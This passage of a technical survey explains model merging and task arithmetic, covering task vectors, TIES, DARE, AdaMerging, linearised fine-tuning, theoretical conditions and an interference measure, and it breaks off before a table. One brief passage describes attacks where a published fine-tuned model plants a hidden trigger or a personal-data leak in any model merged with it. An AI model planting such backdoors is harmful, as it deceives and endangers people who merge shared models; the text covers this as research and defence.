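Text-to-LoRA's hypernetwork receives representations of the task description, the layer and the type of weight matrix, so it can generate different matrices for different places in the model, as HyperFormer++ does. The main difference is that HyperFormer looks up a learned vector for a known task, while Text-to-LoRA calculates one from text and so needs no further training for a new task. One limitation, according to *LatentSkill* (2026), is that Text-to-LoRA doesn't explicitly model how the layers it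 generates will interact.

There are two common ways to train such a generator. *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) runs the model with the generated adapter on labelled examples and passes the error back through the adapter to the generator. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses a teacher, which is a copy of the model with the full text in its prompt. It trains the generator to produce an adapter that makes the model answer as the teacher does, but without the text.

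A hypernetwork returns an adapter for any text, even a description that is vague or unlike anything in its training data. A user can't tell from the adapter alone whether it corresponds to a useful task, and so has to test it on examples. PEARL, by contrast, keeps a distribution over $z$, which stays wide when the experience is uninformative.

### What prompting has replaced

T5 marked tasks with short text labels, such as "cola sentence:" in front of a grammar example, and HyperFormer replaced these labels with learned vectors. For everyday language tasks, most users have since gone back to text, because current language models follow written instructions well enough. As Park and colleagues point out, users can read and edit a prompt, and it works on models such as GPT-6 that are available only through an interface, where nobody outside the company can insert a vector.

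Instructions also provide much of what Sileo and Moens wanted from predicted vectors, because a user can describe the task type and subject. For many language tasks, demonstrations in a prompt replace CAVIA's inner update. The model may still form something like $z$ internally, which is the idea behind activation task vectors, but it needs no separate training. PEARL's approach is harder to replace with a prompt, since in many control problems the agent can discover the task only by acting.

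Hypernetworks remain in use as adapter generators, mainly because long prompts take a lot of compute and memory. Park and colleagues also note that performance can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. An adapter takes up no space in the prompt. *vSFT* (2026) adds that people can store and edit the task as text and turn it into an adapter only when they need it. *SHINE* (2026) generates the adapter in a single pass through the model. Researchers now apply the idea to documents, code repositories and reusable skills for AI agents, and *vSFT* uses it to update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's written feedback.

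Some of these generators still use a small conditioning vector. *MoEGen* (2026) stores a set of short codes, selects a few for each input and uses them to guide a shared hypernetwork, which avoids storing a full adapter for each code. *SHINE* instead gives its hypernetwork the hidden states from every layer of the language model. These carry far more information than HyperFormer's 64 numbers but are less convenient for mapping how tasks relate.

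## Editing a model by adding and subtracting weight differences

Fine-tuning a model on a task produces a weight change for that task directly, without a hypernetwork that has to learn how to generate it. Ilharco and colleagues showed in 2022 that they could edit a model without further training by adding or subtracting these vectors, $\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}$, where $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the fine-tuned and pre-trained weights.

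"Model editing" can also mean changing a single fact. ROME, another method from 2022, can make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by calculating a small correction to the weights of one layer. A weight-difference vector comes from training on a whole dataset, usually changes most of the weights, and affects a broad behaviour such as recognising traffic signs or writing abusive comments. It isn't precise enough to change one statement without affecting anything else. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a method between the two, which first subtracts the weight changes that encode outdated information and then fine-tunes the model on the new information.

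### Addition, negation and analogy

To combine several tasks in one model, one adds their vectors to the pretrained weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\sum_i\tau_i$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling coefficient. To weaken a behaviour, one fine-tunes a copy of the model to show more of it, then subtracts that copy's vector:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\lambda\tau$$

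An analogy is for a task D that has no suitable training data, when A is to B as C is to D. It estimates the missing vector from the other three:

$$\tau_D\approx\tau_C+(\tau_B-\tau_A)$$

This assumes that the change from A to B has the same effect when added to C. Lampinen and McClelland proved that adding a fixed vector can't perform every transformation of a conditioning vector, so it may not work for weights either.

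The arithmetic is easy to follow in a made-up model with only two weights. The pretrained weights are $(1,1)$. Fine-tuning on task 1 gives $(1.6,\,1.0)$ and fine-tuning on task 2 gives $(0.9,\,1.5)$, so the differences are $\tau_1=(0.6,\,0)$ and $\tau_2=(-0.1,\,0.5)$. Adding both at a scale of 0.5 gives

$$(1,1)+0.5\,\big[(0.6,\,0)+(-0.1,\,0.5)\big]=(1.25,\,1.25)$$

Subtracting the first vector at the same scale gives $(0.7,\,1.0)$. This moves the first weight away from the value that suits task 1 and leaves the second weight unchanged.

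Averaging the two fine-tuned models would also give $(1.25,\,1.25)$. With $n$ models, addition at $\lambda=1/n$ is the same as averaging their weights. Averaging eight models leaves each task's change at one-eighth of its strength, which may be too weak. Addition lets the user choose a larger scale.

### Choosing the scale

Ilharco and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by testing values between 0 and 1 on held-out examples. For addition, they kept the value with the best average accuracy across the tasks. For negation, they also measured accuracy on an unrelated control task, because a large enough $\lambda$ would damage the whole model. They picked the value that weakened the target task most while the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on the control task.

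Song and Zheng classify addition as data-free, meaning it needs no training or calibration data. But choosing $\lambda$ this way requires labelled examples, which someone who downloads fine-tuned models may not have. Trying 20 values of a single $\lambda$ takes 20 evaluations. If each of eight tasks had its own coefficient with 20 possible values, trying every combination would take 25.6 billion evaluations.

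### The 2022 experiments

For images, Ilharco and colleagues used CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the text of each possible label. They fine-tuned only the part of CLIP that processes images, separately for each of eight tasks: recognising cars, textures, traffic signs, scenes, two sets of digits and two sets of satellite images. In testing, the merged model chose only among the labels of one dataset at a time, so it didn't have to work out which task an image belonged to.

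Models made by adding the vectors for two tasks kept 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average. The best model made with all eight vectors kept 91.2%. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) later found that the share of accuracy kept after addition varied with the pretrained model, from 77% to 90% across three CLIP models and from 85% to 91% across three T5 text models.

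In the negation experiments, subtracting one task's vector at a time from the largest CLIP model lowered average accuracy on the target task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left target accuracy at 60.9%, so the larger drop came from the task vector's direction and not just its length. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* reports nearly the same result, with 20.6% on the target and 72.7% on the control.

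The toxicity experiment used GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on online comments that people had rated highly toxic, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. They used an automatic classifier to judge the toxicity of the outputs and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
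|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Original minus the toxic vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Subtraction reduced toxic text slightly more than fine-tuning on polite text did, and it raised perplexity less. The original model was already non-toxic about 95% of the time, so the test is weak evidence of how well subtraction would work on models that produce toxic text more often. The test also shows only that the edited model wrote toxic comments less often, not that it had lost the ability to write them.

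One of the analogies was used to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews when only Amazon reviews were labelled. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5 to classify sentiment on Amazon (C), then added the weights of a model trained to predict Yelp text (B) minus those of one trained to predict Amazon text (A). This brought accuracy on Yelp closer to that of a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. The gains were under two percentage points, partly because the Amazon model already did well on Yelp.

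Another experiment used photographs and sketches of objects such as lions and dogs. Combining the vectors for photographed lions, photographed dogs and sketched dogs, for example, improved recognition of sketched lions. On average, accuracy was 3.4 points higher than the pretrained model's, roughly the gain from training on 100 labelled examples of the missing category.

### Trimming and electing signs

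In the two-weight example, task 1 raises the first weight by 0.6 and task 2 lowers it by 0.1, so adding the vectors weakens task 1's change. Conflicts of this kind become more common as the number of tasks grows. Yadav and colleagues introduced TIES-Merging in 2023 to remove them, in three steps:

1. Trim each vector by keeping only its largest entries, whatever their sign, and setting the rest to zero.
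2. For each weight, elect a sign by adding up the remaining entries and taking the sign of the total.
3. Average the entries that have the elected sign, and ignore the others.

The average is then scaled and added to the pretrained model, as in ordinary addition.

Without trimming, the entries for the first weight in the example are $0.6$ and $-0.1$. Their total is $0.5$, so the elected sign is positive, and TIES keeps $0.6$ and drops $-0.1$. For the second weight, only task 2 has a nonzero entry, so TIES keeps $0.5$. The merged difference is $(0.6,\,0.5)$. Adding it at full strength gives $(1.6,\,1.5)$, whereas plain addition gives $(1.5,\,1.5)$.

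The second step goes by the total of the changes, although many descriptions call it a majority vote. A vote between two opposing tasks would end in a tie, and with more tasks, a single large change can outweigh several small ones. The first weight has moved from 1 to 1.6, which suits task 1 exactly, but task 2 needed it to fall to 0.9. TIES assumes that small changes don't matter much, but Song and Zheng point out that a weight with a small change may still be critical for a task. Some later methods therefore use Fisher information or gradients to decide what to keep.

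### Dropping changes at random

DARE (Drop And REscale), which Yu and colleagues introduced, deletes entries without looking at their size. It sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and divides the ones that remain by $1-p$:

$$\hat\tau_j=\frac{m_j}{1-p}\,\tau_j,\qquad m_j=\begin{cases}1&\text{with probability }1-p\\0&\text{with probability }p\end{cases}$$

With $p=0.9$, a change of 0.01 has a 10% chance of becoming 0.1 and a 90% chance of becoming 0, so on average it is still 0.01. Individual weights can end up far from their fine-tuned values. But a layer's output sums contributions from many weights, and when the changes are small, most of these errors cancel.

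DARE reduces direct conflicts because two tasks rarely change the same weight after the deletions: at $p=0.9$, both changes survive at only 1% of positions. However, each vector keeps its average value, so the merged weights are the same on average as with plain addition. Any benefit from DARE alone would have to come from how the network responds to the randomness.

*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* reports that this benefit is small in tests on CLIP and T5, where DARE kept between 0.4 points less and 1.3 points more of the separate models' accuracy than plain addition did. Song and Zheng, however, credit DARE with merging several specialised language models while largely preserving each model's abilities. Both findings can be true if plain addition would also have preserved most of those abilities. DARE's random deletions do show how redundant many fine-tuning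 changes are.

### Learning the coefficients

AdaMerging (Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the pretrained weights and the weight differences fixed, and trains only the coefficients. It needs examples from each task but no labels. For each example, the merged model gives a probability $p_k$ to every possible label $k$, and training reduces the entropy of these probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_kp_k\log_2p_k$$

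If a model is evenly split between two labels, the entropy is 1 bit, and if it gives one of them 99% probability, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. AdaMerging looks for coefficients that lower the entropy, which makes the merged model more confident. This works if confident answers tend to be correct, but the method would also reward a model for becoming sure of a wrong answer. It is much easier to apply to classification than to open-ended writing, which has no fixed list of labels.

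AdaMerging can learn one coefficient for each task or a separate one for each task in every layer. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares the two options on a small CLIP model, using the same eight image tasks as the 2022 experiments, and reports that separate coefficients for each layer work far better.

| Method | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
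|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.1% |
| Weight averaging | 66.0% |
| Plain addition | 69.0% |
| TIES | 72.8% |
| AdaMerging, one coefficient per task | 70.1% |
| AdaMerging, one per task and layer | 80.1% |
| AdaMerging per layer, combined with TIES | 81.1% |
| Eight separately fine-tuned models | 90.5% |

AdaMerging gains only about one point over plain addition with one coefficient per task, and another ten when each layer has its own coefficients. Using a single strength for a whole vector seems to be a poor compromise, perhaps because one task needs its changes mainly in the early layers and another in the late ones.

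Plain addition lowered accuracy on some tasks, which the averages don't show. Compared with the pretrained model, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 55.3% on scenes and from 59.6% to 54.9% on cars. With TIES, accuracy on both tasks was higher than the pretrained model's, at 65.0% on scenes and 64.3% on cars.

### Task singular vectors

TIES and DARE treat each weight separately, although a layer's weights work together as a matrix. Gargiulo and colleagues introduced an approach in 2025 that uses this structure. For each layer, they apply a singular value decomposition to the weight difference, which splits the matrix into simple parts:

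$$\tau=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top$$

When the layer receives an input $x$, part $k$ adds $\sigma_k(v_k\cdot x)\,u_k$ to the output. So $v_k$ is the input pattern the part responds to, $u_k$ is the direction in which it changes the output, and $\sigma_k$ scales that change. The vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the task singular vectors. A few parts usually account for most of what fine-tuning changed, so the method keeps only those with the largest $\sigma_k$ for each task.

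Two tasks can still interfere with each other if their parts respond to similar inputs. Suppose task 1 has a part that responds to $v_1=(1,0)$ and task 2 has one that responds to $v_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$. An input that matches $v_2$ also triggers task 1's change at 60% of full strength, because $v_1\cdot v_2=0.6$. The method therefore replaces the input vectors from all the tasks with the closest set of mutually perpendicular vectors, and does the same for the output vectors.

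In the example, this turns each vector by about 18 degrees. The same input now produces task 1's change at 32% of full strength instead of 60%, and task 2's own change at 95% instead of 100%. The method reduces unwanted overlap between the tasks but slightly weakens each task's own change.

Park and colleagues list it with TIES and DARE as a way to reduce interference between tasks. Unlike TIES, it can find overlaps spread across many weights. It can also leave weights with opposite signs unchanged if the two changes respond to different inputs.

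### Merging language models

Language models suit these methods because many of them start from the same few pretrained models. Song and Zheng describe Chat Vector, a method that transfers conversational ability between languages. It subtracts the weights of an English base model from those of its chat version, then adds the difference to a copy of the base model further trained on another language. The new model can hold a conversation in that language without any chat training in it.

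Merging can also combine skills. In the best-known case, Akiba and colleagues merged a Japanese language model with one specialised in mathematics, using an evolutionary search to choose the mixing weights and the order of layers. The merged model did better on mathematics problems in Japanese than either original model. Song and Zheng note that such searches can require hundreds of trial models, so merging can take a lot of computation.

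They also report that TIES improves substantially on plain addition, particularly with more than three models, and that merged models took a notable share of the top places on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The leaderboard results are weak evidence, though, because, as the survey explains, people searching for merging recipes often try to maximise the leaderboard score itself. A high rank may partly reflect someone trying many recipes on the same tests and submitting the best one.

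It is less clear how merging compares with training one model on all the data. Song and Zheng say that merged instruction-following models are competitive with multi-task training, while Park and colleagues say that merging typically does worse. The result probably depends on how much the tasks have in common. Models trained to follow slightly different kinds of instructions have learned many of the same things, so combining them loses less. The eight image tasks are more varied, and Yang and colleagues got 88.9% on them with joint training, about eight points more than with AdaMerging with TIES.

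Song and Zheng cite other evidence that the better method depends on the tasks. Aakanksha and colleagues found in 2024 that the choice between mixing data and merging models depended strongly on task similarity and on the data. *LoRA Soups* found that merging worked better than mixing data for combining skills. But merging a model trained to write short summaries with one trained to give detailed explanations often makes both abilities worse. A jointly trained model can learn from the prompt which style to use, whereas a merged model's weights are a fixed compromise between the two originals.

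Models are often merged because joint training is impossible. When companies and researchers publish fine-tuned models but keep the training data private, others may have only the weight differences to work with.

Adapters need some extra care. The weight changes for two LoRA adapters are $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$, and adding these is straightforward. If one adds the separate matrices instead, the result is

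$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)=B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1$$

The last two terms combine matrices that were not trained together. Electing signs for the separate matrices is also meaningless, because reversing every sign in both $B$ and $A$ leaves their product unchanged. This helps explain why, as Song and Zheng say, methods for merging whole models don't transfer directly to LoRA. *LoRA Soups* avoids the extra terms by placing the matrices side by side.

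### When one vector carries more than one change

Fine-tuning changes whatever helps the model fit the dataset, not just the behaviour someone wants to add or remove. A model trained on toxic comments also learns about informal English, internet slang and political arguments, so subtracting its vector may weaken that knowledge too. Song and Zheng warn that removing gender bias could likewise make a model worse at factual questions about gender, and that subtracting too large a multiple of a vector can damage the model's fluency.

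Overlap also creates a problem for addition. Suppose two vectors contain the same shared change $s$ and different unique changes $u_1$ and $u_2$. Then

$$\tau_1+\tau_2=2s+u_1+u_2$$

At $\lambda=1$, the shared change $s$ is twice as strong as it should be. Setting $\lambda=0.5$ corrects this but halves the unique changes $u_1$ and $u_2$, so no single $\lambda$ gives $s+u_1+u_2$.

The unwanted part of a vector may even have been added deliberately. Song and Zheng describe attacks in which someone publishes a fine-tuned model that plants a hidden trigger in any model merged with it, or makes the merged model reveal personal information. But they also cite evidence that averaging several models can remove such triggers, since the other models don't contain them.

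One response is to subtract more selectively. Elastic Weight Removal trains a model on false statements, then subtracts the resulting vector, using Fisher information to give more weight to the parameters that matter most. Damirchi and colleagues split each vector into a shared part and a unique part, so a user can give each part its own coefficient.

Their method works on one layer at a time. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight differences for two tasks, it finds the directions in which each can change the layer's output, and builds a matrix that keeps those directions and removes all others:

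$$W_i=U_i\Sigma_iV_i^\top,\qquad P_i=U_iU_i^\top$$

Suppose a layer has three outputs. Task 1 changes the first and second, and task 2 changes the first and third. Applying $P_2$ and then $P_1$ to any vector leaves only its first entry, so the first output is the shared direction. In general, the shared directions are the eigenvectors of $P_1P_2$ with eigenvalue 1, which both $P_1$ and $P_2$ leave unchanged.

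Real directions rarely match perfectly, so Damirchi and colleagues accept eigenvalues above 0.85. For two tasks, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between the matching directions, which means that they can be up to about 23 degrees apart. If $P_{\text{shared}}$ keeps only the accepted directions, the two parts are

$$W_i^{\text{shared}}=P_{\text{shared}}W_i,\qquad W_i^{\text{unique}}=W_i-W_i^{\text{shared}}$$

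This definition of "shared" considers only which output directions the tasks change, not how they change them or for which inputs. If task 1 raises the first output and task 2 lowers it, the method still counts that direction as shared. The weight differences also need to be low-rank, or at least narrow enough to leave some output directions unchanged. A square matrix of full rank can change the output in every direction, so two such matrices would appear to share every direction.

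Damirchi and colleagues first tested the method on the eight image tasks. They calculated the shared part for each of the 28 pairs of tasks and used these parts as additional vectors with their own coefficients.

| Method | Original vectors only | With shared parts added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 69.0% | 73.6% |
| AdaMerging, per task | 70.1% | 75.1% |
| AdaMerging, per layer | 80.1% | 82.5% |

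The method helped in all three cases, but the gains may not be due entirely to the split, because the 28 extra vectors add many more coefficients to adjust. In the first row, the version with shared parts also learned its coefficients from labelled examples. Its accuracy on MNIST, one of the digit tasks, fell from 97.3% to 88.5%. The best result, 82.5%, is only 1.4 points above AdaMerging with TIES.

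The other two tests used only the unique parts. In image generators, combining several whole vectors for artistic styles can spoil the pictures. Damirchi and colleagues combined only the vectors' unique parts, which preserved quality no matter how many styles they mixed. In language models, they subtracted only the unique part of the toxic vector. They report that this reduced toxicity by 47% on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful statements about minority groups, and preserved performance on general knowledge. Subtracting the whole vector had lowered scores on knowledge and reasoning tests.

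The split depends on which other vectors are available for comparison. For example, if none of them comes from training on informal English, the method will treat a toxic vector's changes to how the model handles informal English as unique to that vector and subtract them along with the toxicity.

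## When weight differences combine cleanly and when they interfere

Adding weight differences often works, but it is not guaranteed to. Each layer works on the output of the layer before, so a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in another. For example, a network that computes $w_2w_1x$ with both pretrained weights equal to 1 outputs $x$. Task 1 raises $w_1$ to 2, task 2 raises $w_2$ to 2, and either change alone adds $x$ to the output. If the effects added, the merged network would output $3x$. It outputs $4x$, because the second layer also doubles the first layer's change.

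The extra $x$ is interference, the difference between the merged model's output and the output expected if the effects of the separate vectors added. The two weight differences, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are perpendicular and change different weights, so a merging rule that resolves sign conflicts would have nothing to correct.

Smaller changes interfere much less. If each task raised its weight by only 0.1, the merged output would be $1.21x$ against a prediction of $1.2x$. Song and Zheng give a general bound of this type for the average of two models:

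$$\mathcal L\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big)\le\frac{\mathcal L(\theta_1)+\mathcal L(\theta_2)}{2}+\frac{L}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the loss and $L$ is an upper bound on how quickly its gradient changes. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay close together, which keeps the last term small.

The bound explains why merging seldom ruins a model completely, but not why the merged model keeps both skills. If $\mathcal L$ is the loss on task 1, the second model's loss may be very high, and the bound allows the averaged model's loss to be halfway between that and the first model's low loss.

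### Approximating the network by a linear one

One early explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this with the first-order expansion around the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\tau^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

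The gradient measures how much the output for input $x$ changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in $\tau$, so the effect of $\tau_1+\tau_2$ equals the sum of their separate effects. For the two-weight network, the gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(x,x)$ and the approximation gives $3x$.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the eight image tasks from the 2022 experiments, then applied the task vectors to the linear approximation of the network. For the smallest CLIP model, average accuracy after adding all eight vectors was 71.4% with the real network but 57.1% with the approximation. The difference would have been small if fine-tuning had stayed in the linear range, so the merged model also depends on the nonlinear part of the network.

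### Weight disentanglement

Even a linear network could fail at task arithmetic. Suppose the vector for satellite images also adds 3 to the score for one make of car on every photograph of a car. The effects of the car and satellite vectors would add exactly, but the merged model would predict that make far too often.

For addition to work, each vector should change the network's output only on its own task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this weight disentanglement. If $D_t$ is the set of inputs for task $t$, and these sets don't overlap, a network is disentangled for the vectors $\tau_t$ when

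$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=g_0(x)+\sum_t g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t)$$

where $g_t$ is zero for inputs outside $D_t$ and $g_0$ is zero for inputs that belong to any of the tasks. On a photograph of a car, only the car term remains, so the merged model gives the same output as a model with the car vector alone. The functions $g_t$ don't have to be linear. The definition also doesn't require accuracy, since a merged model can faithfully reproduce the answers of a bad car classifier.

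To measure how far a real network is from this ideal, they compare the merged model's answers with those of each single-vector model:

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\Pr_{x\sim D_t}\big[\hat y(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t)\neq\hat y(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted label. In CLIP, this error is small near the pretrained weights and grows when the coefficients exceed 1. This is consistent with practice, where the best coefficients are usually below 1 and addition works better after short fine-tuning with small steps.

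The requirement that inputs don't overlap suits image classification, where each task has its own pictures. It suits language models less well, because the same prompt can belong to two tasks. A request to write malware, for example, is an input for both a coding task and a safety task.

### Fine-tuning inside the linear approximation

The linear approximation of CLIP was more disentangled than CLIP itself but worse at the individual tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the linear approximation directly, so that training would find vectors suited to it. The table shows average accuracy after adding all eight vectors, and accuracy on the target task after subtracting that task's vector.

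| Method | Addition, smallest CLIP | Addition, largest CLIP | Negation, smallest CLIP (lower is better) | Negation, largest CLIP (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4% | 64.4% | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 85.1% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary vectors in the linear approximation | 57.1% | 75.2% | 14.8% | 12.1% |
| Fine-tuning in the linear approximation | 76.5% | 88.5% | 10.9% | 7.9% |

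Linearised fine-tuning does best in every column, and in the negation tests all the edited models have about the same accuracy on the control task. In the addition tests, the gain is 5.1 points for the smallest model but only 3.4 for the largest. Larger models are more disentangled to begin with, perhaps because each weight has to change less.

The user has to keep the linearised network, which takes two to three times as long to produce an answer and about twice as much compute to train. Linearising also doesn't always improve accuracy. With a network pretrained on ImageNet labels instead of CLIP's images and text, the linearised version kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy after addition (66.1% against 52.2%), but its absolute accuracy was lower (41.8% against 54.9%) because it had learned the individual tasks less well.

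Gradients help explain when a linearised network is disentangled. Training it on examples $x_\nu$ changes its output for another input $x$ by

$$\sum_\nu\beta_\nu\,k(x_\nu,x),\qquad k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

where training determines the numbers $\beta_\nu$. If the gradients for satellite images are perpendicular to those for car photographs, $k$ is zero between the two sets, and training on one leaves the other unchanged. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove a more general version using the eigenfunctions of $k$, the basic patterns from which the linearised network builds everything it learns. Task arithmetic works if each task uses only patterns that are zero on the other tasks' inputs. In CLIP, the patterns used for a satellite task were much stronger on satellite images than on photographs of cars.

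This separation seems to come from pretraining. The smallest model, fine-tuned from random weights, averaged 48.5% on the separate tasks, but adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. Linearising the model didn't help without pretraining, as it averaged 27.8% on the separate tasks and 3.8% after the vectors were added.

### When addition and negation provably work

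*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions that don't rely on a linear approximation. It studies a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task has two labels and one pattern $\mu$, a vector of length 1. Every token in an input is $\mu$, $-\mu$ or something that doesn't affect the label, and the label depends on whether $\mu$ or $-\mu$ occurs more often. The relation between two tasks is then a single number, $\alpha=\mu_1^\top\mu_2$, which is positive for aligned tasks, zero for irrelevant ones and negative for contradictory ones.

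They consider the merged model $\theta_0+\tau_1+\lambda\tau_2$ and prove that it does well on both tasks if

$$\alpha\ge0\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda\ge1-\alpha+\beta$$

where $\beta$ is a small constant, provided $\lambda$ isn't so large that $\lambda\beta$ becomes a sizeable error. A rough calculation shows where the condition comes from. Suppose each vector strengthens the response to its own pattern by 1 and to the other task's pattern by $\alpha$. The merged model then responds to task 2's pattern with strength $\lambda+\alpha$, which has to reach about 1. At $\alpha=0.5$, half of that comes from task 1's vector, so $\lambda=0.5$ is enough. At $\alpha=-0.5$, task 2 needs $\lambda=1.5$. But the response to task 1's pattern is $1+\lambda\alpha$, which falls to 0.25. No coefficient serves both tasks when they contradict each other.

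The pattern is reversed for negation. If the tasks are irrelevant to each other or contradictory, a suitable $\lambda$ lets the model fail at task 2 while keeping task 1, but this gets harder as the tasks become more aligned. In the theorem, forgetting task 2 only means having a high loss on it. The result for irrelevant tasks therefore doesn't require removing anything, because the model never learned task 2 and its loss is already high at $\lambda=0$.

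Li and colleagues checked the three cases on an image transformer that classifies coloured digits as odd or even. They varied how closely the colours matched the answer. The table gives accuracy with the best $\lambda$ for each goal.

| Relation between the tasks | Goal: do both (task 1 / task 2) | Goal: keep task 1, forget task 2 (task 1 / task 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8% / 88.4% | 95.0% / 50.3% |
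| Aligned | 95.6% / 92.5% | 95.2% / 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 79.5% / 62.5% | 94.2% / 5.0% |

The 5.0% in the last row is well below the 50% that guessing would score, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain it. In the contradictory pair, 95% of the odd digits are red in task 1 and 5% are red in task 2. A model that followed task 1's colours and ignored the digits' shapes would score about 5% on task 2. The edited model probably does something close to that.

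Another theorem covers a new task whose pattern partly overlaps with the patterns of known tasks. In one test with coloured digits, adding 1.2 times one vector and subtracting 0.6 times another gave 91.7% on a third task, close to the 92.2% from fine-tuning on it directly. The coefficients were chosen by trying many pairs on the third task itself, so the test shows that a good combination exists, but not how to find it without labelled examples.

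The language-model test shows that negation has side effects. Li and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter book. The overlap between the model's text and the original fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The theory predicts this order, but the overlap fell noticeably even for the least related book.

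$\alpha$ has no exact counterpart in real tasks, which involve many patterns spread over many layers. In the experiments, Li and colleagues estimated it from the similarity of the fine-tuned models' outputs. They also lowered the threshold in the theorem for new tasks from just above 1 to just above 0.2 to compare the theorem with the results on the coloured digits. The theory is therefore a better guide to which pairs of tasks will combine than to which coefficients to use.

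### The interaction ratio

*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, August 2026) measures interference in language models directly, by comparing the merged model's next-token probabilities with a prediction that assumes the vectors don't interact.

The prediction uses logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Let $\ell_0$ be the base model's logits for a prompt, and let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the logits after adding vector A or vector B alone. Vector A changes the logits by $\ell_A-\ell_0$ and vector B changes them by $\ell_B-\ell_0$. If neither vector alters the other's effect, adding both gives

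$$\ell_{\text{add}}=\ell_0+(\ell_A-\ell_0)+(\ell_B-\ell_0)=\ell_A+\ell_B-\ell_0$$

In terms of probabilities, $p_{\text{add}}$ is proportional to $p_Ap_B/p_0$. Adding changes in probability directly could give impossible results, such as a probability of 1.1 if each vector alone raised a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The prediction uses the real outputs with A alone and B alone, so the nonlinear effect of a single vector does not show up as interference.

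Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the base model gives them equal logits. Vector A alone puts the first token ahead by 1.5, and vector B alone puts it ahead by 0.5. The predicted gap is the sum, 2.0, which gives the first token a probability of 0.88. If the merged model's gap is 1.2, the probability is 0.77.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two distributions $p$ and $q$ by comparing each with their average $m$:

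$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

In the example it is about 0.011. Whether that is a lot depends on how far the merged model has moved from the base model, so Zhu and colleagues divide by that distance:

$$R=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{JSD}(p_{AB},\,p_{\text{add}})\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{JSD}(p_{AB},\,p_0)\big]}$$

Here $p_{AB}$ is the merged model's distribution. In the example, the merged model gives the first token a probability of 0.77 and the base model gives it 0.5. The divergence between the two distributions is about 0.040, so the ratio is about 28%. Zhu and colleagues average the numerator and denominator separately over 60 prompts of each type and 36 combinations of coefficients from 0.2 to 1.2 before dividing. They also rescale all the vectors to the same length, because a short vector could look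 additive simply because it barely changes the model.

This ratio measures a different property from weight disentanglement. If vector B changed the model's answers to task A's prompts by the same amount with or without vector A, the ratio would be zero even though the model was not disentangled.

### Which vectors interfere, and on which prompts

Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for mathematics, code, general instructions and safety, with three random seeds per task. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and repeated part of the study on Llama-3.1-8B and with full fine-tuning of the smallest Qwen model. They mainly compared merging the code vector with the safety vector and merging it with the mathematics vector.

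On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ratio on code prompts was 8.5% for code with safety and 2.5% for code with mathematics, a difference of 6.0 percentage points. On mathematics prompts, the difference was 0.1 points. The table shows this difference for each model, with dashes where Zhu and colleagues didn't plan a test.

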